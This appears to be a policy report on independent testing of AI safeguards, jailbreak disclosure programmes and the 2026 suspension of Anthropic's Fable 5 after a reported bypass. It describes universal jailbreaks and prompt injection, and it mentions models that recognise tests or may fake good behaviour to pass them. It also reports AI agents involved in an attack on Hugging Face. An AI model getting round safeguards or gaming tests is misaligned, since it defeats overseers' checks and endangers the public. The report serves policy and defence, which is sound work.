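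Anthropic let both institutes attack several successive versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found universal jailbreaks, among other weaknesses, and Anthropic changed the design of the filters. They also had live signals from the filters and worked with the companies over a long period, which reportedly led to more sophisticated findings and faster fixes.

The companies and the institutes want these partnerships to continue, so they have reason to praise them. Nobody repeated the tests with ordinary customer access for comparison, and some of the dozen flaws might have been found that way too. Still, the number of repairs is a good argument for requiring the testers' level of access before a high-risk release. Providing it requires little from the developer beyond staff time and careful security.

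Access to a model's internals helps testers estimate the rate of rare failures with far fewer samples and investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues also propose that testers compute a statistical signature of the model, to confirm that customers get the same model they tested. For testing a filter on a hosted chatbot, access to internals probably helps less than access to a version without safeguards, because real attackers can't see the internals either. For testing an open-weight model, access to internals is essential because every attacker will have it.

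Internal documents can show what the developer knew. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique and written answers to questions, and let it interview key employees. The review concerned the model's own conduct, not jailbreaks, but similar documents could show that a company's own red team had warned against a release. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, it also saw what Anthropic had redacted and judged whether the stated reasons were good.

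Such access is becoming more common. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. But documents alone may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Auditors need to question the people who wrote the documents, so a regulator's access rule should also cover interviews.

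### Keeping testers independent

The developer often pays for the test, directly or indirectly. After OpenAI's agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This shows that an investigator without $400,000 to spare needs help from the company it is investigating, but not that METR went easy on OpenAI.

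Financial auditing has had the same problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. For the most demanding audits, someone other than the company should pay the auditor. A regulator could do this by collecting a fee from developers and assigning testers from an approved list.

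Familiarity can also make testers less critical. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which the SAFE AI Act would require. Chiodo fears that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will hesitate to criticise their new friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Embedded evaluators would still see things that visitors miss, so rotating them every year or so seems better than keeping them out.

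Testers' pay should also reward success, because a flat fee gives them no financial reason to keep going after a first week without findings. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical red team large bonuses for evading safeguards and no shares in the developer. They also drop contractors who do much worse than their peers, because testers who get bored stop looking for weaknesses.

California has begun to regulate AI testers. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Stan reports that the state must certify these organisations by January 2028. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the other law, AB 1405, creates a register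 of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. That is a fair concern for companies that operate in many places, and California could address much of it by recognising auditors accredited elsewhere. A bigger weakness is that a voluntary framework improves the supply of good testers but doesn't require developers to hire them.

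### How a safety case works

A test report covers only what the testers looked at, so the developer still has to explain, in a safety case, why the results justify a release. A safety case applies only to a stated use, so one written for a public chatbot doesn't cover the same model used in a laboratory.

The example by Clymer and colleagues, which AISI published in May 2025, concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could give novices real help in causing large-scale harm. The example's top claim is that, with safeguards on, the assistant does not increase expected harm by more than a set threshold. The developer sets the threshold in the example, but in a regulated industry the regulator should set or at least approve it.

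Experts first use capability tests to identify the route through which the assistant could add serious risk. They then write a set of requests that a novice taking that route would need answered. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer plots how many requests each tester gets answered against the hours that tester spent evading the safeguards.

To turn those hours into risk, the developer calculates expected yearly harm:

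R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The function p(t) gives the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success, which safeguards lower by slowing novices down. For example, if a novice needs 40 answers and can use two a day, the work takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will give up before then.

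Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success does £100 million of damage, and 1 per cent of attempts succeed without the assistant. The expected harm is £10 million a year. If an unprotected assistant raises the success rate to 5 per cent, the expected harm rises to £50 million. With safeguards, the rate might be 1.5 per cent and the expected harm £15 million, so the protected assistant adds £5 million. It passes if the threshold for added harm is £8 million. But if there are actually 20 attempts a year, the assistant adds £10 million and fails, even though the red team's results are the same.

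The full argument contains several further claims, and each can stop being true after release.

| Claim | Evidence in the example | What would make it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests | A new ability opens another route, or skilled groups also benefit |
| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert judgement | Attackers adopt a different method |
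| The released safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones | A comparison of the two set-ups | The developer changes a filter or offers a new form of access |
| Testers are at least as capable and motivated as novices | Their credentials, pay and resources | Novices get better attack tools than the testers had |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that faked good behaviour is unlikely to survive testing | Models get better at recognising tests |
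| Risk would stay below the threshold for a month even if the safeguards suddenly failed | The risk formula and simulations | Attempts become more common, or harm follows within days |
| The developer will correct problems within a month | Written policies | The developer misses a deadline |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Someone steals the weights, or the developer drops a commitment |

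Most of these claims rest at least partly on expert judgement, so a regulator should ask who the experts were, who paid them and how much they disagreed. Some of the evidence is also dated. One step in the example is the claim that models in 2025 could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Leading models now often recognise when they are being tested, so a developer would need new evidence for that step.

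In one simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within one month would have time to spare. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the risk model is simple and highly uncertain, and that their method doesn't work for harms that take only a few answers from the model or a few days. For those harms, a developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that only vetted people can use it.

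A safety case should therefore expire automatically when one of its conditions fails. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audit certificates name the model version and safeguards they cover, and lapse after any important change. The developer should have to report such changes, because outsiders may not notice, for example, that it has loosened a filter.

### Where a failed red-team exercise fits

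A red team's failure to break the safeguards supports the developer's estimate of how much time attackers need, which is central to the case. But a complete failure also makes that time harder to estimate. If ten testers each spend 100 hours and get nothing, the developer's graph is a flat line at zero, with no data past the hundredth hour. A novice who works on a project for several months may well spend longer than that. The developer therefore has to extrapolate, and should use the most pessimistic line that fits the results.

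A red team's failure to break the safeguards is also weak evidence if the team was less capable than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their red team search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and give it at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers will have.

A failed attack, even by skilled testers, is no evidence that experts identified the right route to harm, that the developer will fix the next jailbreak promptly, or that a successful attacker would do only £100 million of damage. If a company reports only that five experts tried for 200 hours and failed, the regulator should return the submission and ask for evidence on these three points.

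### Who has to prove what

Regulators and companies often disagree about what should happen when there is little evidence either way. Some people want to wait for strong evidence of harm before making rules, because a premature rule can address the wrong problem. When California's governor vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in high-risk settings. Rules are also hard to remove once companies have built departments around them.

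Others reply that waiting rewards developers for not looking for risks. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group, cites the tobacco industry as a warning that companies can mislead the public about risks even when evidence exists. ARI expects that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials will enforce California's SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

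A developer's financial incentive to test depends on whether it needs the results to release a model. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a day from a new model. A thorough test costs $500,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw that delays the release by 30 days, so testing costs the developer $6.5 million on average. If rules apply only after someone has shown harm, the developer can skip the test and lose nothing until something goes wrong. Requiring the results before release would make skipping the test cost $1 million a day in lost earnings.

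The best reply from those who want to wait is that "nobody has looked" could justify almost any rule, because nobody can prove that a harm will never happen. They can fairly ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen before a company has to spend millions ruling it out. They can also point out that voluntary testing has already produced a lot of evidence, including jailbreaks in every system AISI tested.

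The best counterargument is that companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like, and that for some harms the first strong evidence is a disaster. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States began requiring approval for new drugs only after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also give a more encouraging example from 1926, when aviation industry leaders pushed for federal safety rules because they thought flying would not succeed commercially without them.

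The two sides disagree less if the law separates a duty to test from a duty to restrict. A plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify requiring tests, because testing is a small burden compared with the harm and produces the evidence that everyone lacks. Restrictions on a product should normally require supporting test results. The main exception is for irreversible steps, such as publishing a powerful model's weights.

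A developer may still withhold the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. A regulator could likewise assume that a safeguard is ineffective until the developer lets someone test it. Some requests for access will be excessive, so the developer needs a quick way to appeal.

### Carnegie's proposals for California

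In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published proposals by Singer and colleagues. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. To address this, they propose combining disclosure by companies with verification by public bodies, as SB 53 does. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote before the state passed the law.

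Singer and colleagues want California to build a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also identify early decisions that will affect how well verification works, such as which companies the rules cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort through incident reports. Of these decisions, the level of detail matters most for security testing, because officials can't check whether a company has kept a vague promise.

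The proposals are a sensible way to act before the evidence is complete, and they fit a duty to test. Their success depends on verification that California can't yet carry out at scale, and the certified organisations under SB 813 may not exist until 2028. Until then, the state will mostly have to trust what companies report. It could rely less on that trust by asking companies for their raw test records now and having a few experts recheck a random sample.

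### Cost, trade secrets and scarce experts

Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, notes doubts about whether overseeing AI is possible or affordable, and argues that laws like California's become outdated almost immediately. Cost is a serious objection for small companies but a weak one for large ones. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin. For a start-up with revenue of $2 million, even the cheapest audit in the table would take 15 per cent. Start-ups that build on a larger company's model should be able to rely on that company's audit and test only what they have added.

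Companies also have good reason to worry about their secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research from at least two leading AI developers, and an auditor who works for several competitors could leak ideas between them. Companies considering a merger already handle this problem with "clean teams", which see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Auditors could work on the AI developer's premises or on monitored computers. Anthropic and AISI have also tried software that hides each side's data from the other, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These measures don't eliminate the risk, so testers should get only the access they need to check a particular claim. For example, they don't need the company's training code to test whether customers can extract weapons advice.

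The shortage of experts will probably be the hardest objection to overcome. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. These experts are in demand everywhere. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI and another author to the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also make strict independence rules harder to sustain, because each cooling-off period takes a qualified person out of a small pool. Regulators can use these experts well by reserving deep testing for the few models that could do the most damage, and by sharing results so that countries don't each spend months attacking the same chatbot.

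## How outside researchers report flaws and what protects them

Outside researchers can ease the shortage of experts, because many look for flaws without being hired to. Their work makes a product safer only if the developer hears about the flaw and acts on it. Conventional software has had a system for this since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University began taking reports of flaws and arranging fixes with the companies affected. No equivalent system works reliably for jailbreaks.

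### What happens to someone who finds a jailbreak

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who tests AI safeguards, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI at the email address its bounty programme gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way to know. One case doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general.

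Outside researchers may break a developer's usage policy just by testing for flaws, because these policies forbid people from trying to get harmful answers. Researchers who find a flaw then have to work out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and found that many AI researchers didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

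According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement before submitting anything. Someone who is turned down or won't sign has no official way to report the jailbreak, and posting it on social media would reveal it to attackers.

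The developer then decides whether the jailbreak qualifies for a reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered its full reward in April 2026 for one prompt that got answers to all five of its questions without setting off moderation. Such conditions reasonably limit payments, but a jailbreak that gets answers to only four of the five questions could still be dangerous.

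Even well-connected researchers can't be sure that a company will fix the flaws they report. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has contacts at others. He finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the confidentiality agreement may prevent the researcher from warning that competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms, but the companies' own pages confirm the two researchers' account of the confidentiality rules.

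### The Edinburgh survey of 264 vendors

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh checked how 264 companies handle reports of flaws. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting any kind of security flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that named jailbreaks, 27 per cent accepted reports of them.

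That last figure rests on 11 policies, three that accepted jailbreaks and eight that excluded them. If one company changed its policy, the figure would move by nine percentage points. The three companies that accept jailbreaks make up about 1 per cent of the sample, and most of the others don't address the question, so the figure doesn't mean that 27 per cent of AI vendors accept jailbreaks.

Companies were much keener to hear about flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Nine of the ten policies that named model extraction (stealing a model, for instance by copying its behaviour) accepted reports of it, and ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection. Bounty programmes come from computer security, where a flaw usually harms the company or its customer, whereas a jailbreak often harms someone with no connection to either.

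The researchers took their sample from lists of AI products in nine categories published by the market research firm Gartner. The lists include the makers of well-known chatbots along with many companies that sell data analysis tools to other businesses. Only 8 per cent of model providers lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of data science and machine learning platforms, so the overall figure of 36 per cent overstates how often the leading developers lack one. The lists also leave out most small firms that add someone else's model to their website. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look at such firms suggests that they haven't adopted policies on AI flaws either.

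A policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover it in practice. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention such flaws. The survey measured only what companies had published, not how they treated the people who wrote to them, so a policy that mentions AI may also not be followed in practice.

Several large developers have changed their programmes since the researchers finished collecting policies in August 2025. Google opened a dedicated AI reward programme that October that excludes jailbreaks. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that also excludes them, though it covers prompt injection that hijacks a customer's agent at least half the time. That threshold is too high for a regulator to copy, because attackers can repeat an attack that works less often until it succeeds.

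After the US government objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in that model. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000. The table shows the main routes for reporting a serious jailbreak as of August 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | Reward for a jailbreak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
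| Anthropic, biology | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Up to $35,000 | Finders need consent to disclose even a fixed jailbreak |
| Anthropic, hacking | Anyone | None | Covers only Fable 5 |
| OpenAI, biology | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | $50,000 | No route for people who won't sign |
| Google | Any user, through feedback buttons or a legal form | None | Nowhere to describe the method |
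| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None | No sign that anyone reads the report |

These changes help people who find flaws in the most capable models, but a regulator can't tell from them whether any of the 96 vendors that lacked a reporting channel has since opened one.

### Why developers restrict or refuse reports

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as jailbreaks they haven't blocked yet. Anthropic's agreement also covers its test questions and filter details, which would help an attacker prepare.

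The agreements go further than this. Anthropic's covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's April terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The best defence of such terms is that even a fixed jailbreak can help someone find a new one. That justifies withholding the exact prompts, perhaps for a long time, but not stopping a researcher from ever saying that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

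Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public, since developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. They can't prove the motive. But developers also grade the reports themselves, so when a bounty programme announces no winners, outsiders can't tell whether no attack succeeded or the grading was very strict.

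Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 is evidence that reporting can work with less secrecy. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Biology may call for more caution than hacking, but a researcher could still safely tell another developer privately about a biological jailbreak.

Google objects to rewarding jailbreak reports at all. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google asks people to report these issues through its products instead. It also states in its policy, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

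The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is convincing when a chatbot merely swears at the person who asked it to, but not when the answer helps that person hurt someone else. Google has reason not to promise a complete fix, because one is difficult, but it could still accept a report and block the method described in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried Google's in-product reporting options, they could flag a bad answer but not explain how they had obtained it.

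The number of worthless reports is a stronger reason for caution. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how AI-generated reports are burdening open-source maintainers. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns standard identification numbers to software flaws, said that AI was adding work at every stage from checking reports to repairing flaws. A company that receives 1,000 reports a month and needs half an hour to check each one needs about three full-time employees for the task, which OpenAI can easily afford but a start-up with ten staff can't.

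### Better programmes at each developer

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly published *From bugs to bypasses*, guidance for developers who want outsiders to report ways around their safeguards. It adapts methods from conventional software security and, according to Professional Security, draws partly on AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan agent competition. The two bodies hope that programmes for reporting these flaws will keep safeguards effective after release and encourage responsible reporting.

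They also warn that sorting through the reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer should have good basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The advice is sensible for a small firm, which would gain little from inviting reports that nobody there can act on. A company that sells one of the world's most capable models shouldn't be able to use it as an excuse for not inviting reports.

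Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year round and on a wide range of harms. OpenAI and Anthropic now have permanent programmes for biology, so the remaining gaps are other subjects, other companies and people who refuse to sign an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that developers publish grading criteria detailed enough for an expert to tell beforehand whether a jailbreak would qualify, and that an independent expert hear appeals.

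Their most useful proposal for a regulator is to limit what researchers must keep confidential and for how long. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, traditionally a few months in computer security. They could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. The time limit gives the developer a reason to hurry, because under a permanent confidentiality agreement, a company that takes a year to fix a jailbreak suffers no more embarrassment than one that takes a day.

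### One report for several companies

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models has to contact each developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Developers rarely pass reports on, and they have little commercial reason to help a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about such flaws, but outsiders don't know how much the members share.

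Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the flaw against a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearing house would also pay rewards from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

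These figures would give a regulator information that no developer now provides. But a clearing house that depends on developers for money and cooperation would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client. A company that ignores emails today could also decline to join. The clearing house would need specialists who can tell whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate, and strong security, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many products.

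FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released as a demonstration in July 2026, provides part of this system. The person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material can be a crime, so the tool doesn't accept those reports and directs the person to the proper authorities. For other reports, it asks only the questions relevant to the flaw, and six answers are compulsory.

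The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it. The person can choose among them, or download the report and send it themselves. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose specialists will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue public notices and identification numbers, so that a business using an affected model learns about the flaw.

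Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing FLARE-AI, and had security researchers test early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. They haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. At its launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and it can't make any of them respond. It doesn't store the reports centrally, which protects them from theft but prevents it from producing the statistics a clearing house could.

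Sending a report to more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients has a 1 per cent chance of leaking an unfixed jailbreak, the chance that at least one does is about 11 per cent. A serious jailbreak should therefore go first to the affected developers and a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and to public databases only after a fix.

The US government is setting up its own clearing house under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes it as a voluntary body that will coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. According to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), the order responds to AI models that are good at finding flaws in other software. The clearing house may not handle jailbreaks.

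### Safe harbour and its limits

A safe harbour matters most to researchers who have no contract with the developer. In interviews described by Lawfare, researchers worried about companies' terms of service, US and UK computer crime laws, US copyright law and defamation. Someone may give up a project because of these risks even if nobody threatens to sue, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the problem.

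In the United States, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should avoid using the main computer crime law to charge people who research security in good faith. This is a policy, not a change in the law. The blogger Dissent (2022), in *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”*, quotes a warning that researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court and that it doesn't protect them from civil lawsuits.

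US copyright law also forbids getting around the technical locks on copyrighted software. Security researchers have had an exemption since 2015, but research on whether a model is biased or gives harmful answers may not count as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a broader exemption for AI research. *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, reports that the ruling clarified some points but didn't grant the protection the company had asked for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that good-faith AI research still lacks a clear legal safe harbour. The office considers such requests every three years, so the next round is due in 2027.

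Companies can promise researchers more protection than the law provides. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour terms in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18 per cent of the others. These terms may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the terms belong to. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

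In January HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems, including tests that don't fit the usual definition of security research. But a company can give permission only for its own systems. If a researcher tests an airline's chatbot that runs on another company's model, the airline's promise doesn't bind the model's developer. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either, although its permission would make it harder to argue that the researcher had no authority to test.

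### When a report becomes evidence against the developer

A developer may also avoid recording a flaw because, if a model later helps someone cause harm, the victims could use the record in court as proof that the company knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could deter developers from documenting risks. They suggest this may explain why some reports go unanswered.

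The evidence that companies worry about liability is reasonably good. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm linked to the most advanced AI, but it withdrew its support after public criticism. This doesn't show that OpenAI or any other developer ignores reports for legal reasons, because an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

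Ignoring a report is also legally risky. The researcher's sent email can show that the company was warned, and a court may think worse of a company that did nothing after a warning than of one that tried to fix the flaw. Liability can therefore encourage developers to fix flaws, as long as they can't avoid learning about them. Bounty programmes that accept only a few applicants make it easier for developers to remain unaware of flaws.

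A legislature could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to record every report, while providing that the record alone doesn't prove negligence. A court would still look at what the developer did next. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company that can't be sued over a recorded flaw has less reason to fix it.

### What a regulator can do

The cheapest step is to require every developer to have a channel:

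> A developer must publish a contact through which anyone can report a jailbreak or prompt injection without first having to apply for a place or sign a confidentiality agreement.

Developers could still run private bounties with stricter terms for people who want payment or special access. A small company that builds on someone else's model could meet this duty with an email address and a procedure for passing reports to the model's developer. The company's reporting form should ask for the exact product and version, and whether the person reporting the flaw has already published it. Longpre and colleagues found that the people who sort reports consider it critical to know whether a flaw is already public, yet hardly any existing form asks.

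SpaceXAI already had an address, so a channel alone isn't enough. A regulator can also set response times:

> A developer must confirm receipt of a report within two working days and give the person who reported the flaw a decision, with reasons, within 14 days.

A credible report of a universal jailbreak would also trigger the much shorter deadline for blocking it. Piao and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI already included some commitment on response, compared with 31 per cent of the others, so requiring one wouldn't be unusual. The main danger is that companies flooded with junk reports will start sending automated rejections. Letting them answer duplicates together would help with the volume, and checking a random sample of their rejections would help deter automated ones.

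Protecting researchers is harder, because most regulators can't change criminal or copyright law. They may be able to control what developers do:

> A developer must not sue a person, or close their account, for testing its safeguards if the person uses only their own accounts and data, collects no more harmful material than they need to prove the flaw, reports the flaw promptly, and keeps it confidential until it is fixed or 90 days have passed.

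The condition on harmful material exists because someone who extracts a complete set of weapon instructions has created a new danger, whatever their intentions. It also means that developers should accept redacted evidence. Separately, a regulator could make confidentiality terms unenforceable when they stop a researcher from informing the government or another affected developer. That would fix one of the worst features of the present agreements without making any jailbreak public.

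The most ambitious option is for the regulator to receive reports itself. It would then know about weaknesses before they caused an incident, which California's incident reporting system doesn't guarantee. AISI has the staff to reproduce a jailbreak and judge its severity, but most regulators don't, so they would have to hire experts or pay a body such as CERT/CC. FLARE-AI can't yet fill this role because it doesn't prepare reports in the form particular regulators require.

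A regulator with a small budget could accept only reports that a developer has failed to answer in time and reports of flaws that affect several companies. If 5 per cent of 1,000 monthly reports met either condition, it would have 50 a month to examine. It would need to decide beforehand which of its staff may see them, since attackers would have good reason to steal details of unfixed jailbreaks.

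## How to judge a reported bypass and respond

When someone reports a working jailbreak, a regulator may have to decide how dangerous it is before any outsider has reproduced it. US officials faced this decision in June 2026, two days after Anthropic launched its most capable public model. They had no agreed way to rate the report, and their response took the model offline for almost three weeks.

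### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend software. When Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April, it warned that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

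On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that people could jailbreak both models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had written a report describing a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

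Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration told the company to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

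Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 US companies and federal agencies got access. Fable 5 stayed offline until the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

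### What the technique was said to achieve

The fullest public description is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on the day the controls ended. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the bypass looking minor. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

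Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the flaws, which it called minor and already known. Leaving out the exploit code was an important omission because Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to stop the model from writing exploits. Anthropic considers the demonstration part of "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That may be right for a simple, known flaw, but a regulator who read only the first statement would not have known about the exploit code.

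Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the reported abilities as, "by all accounts", not cutting-edge.

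Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the order was misguided and that the model had done useful work for defenders. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she has relevant expertise and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic report in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her.

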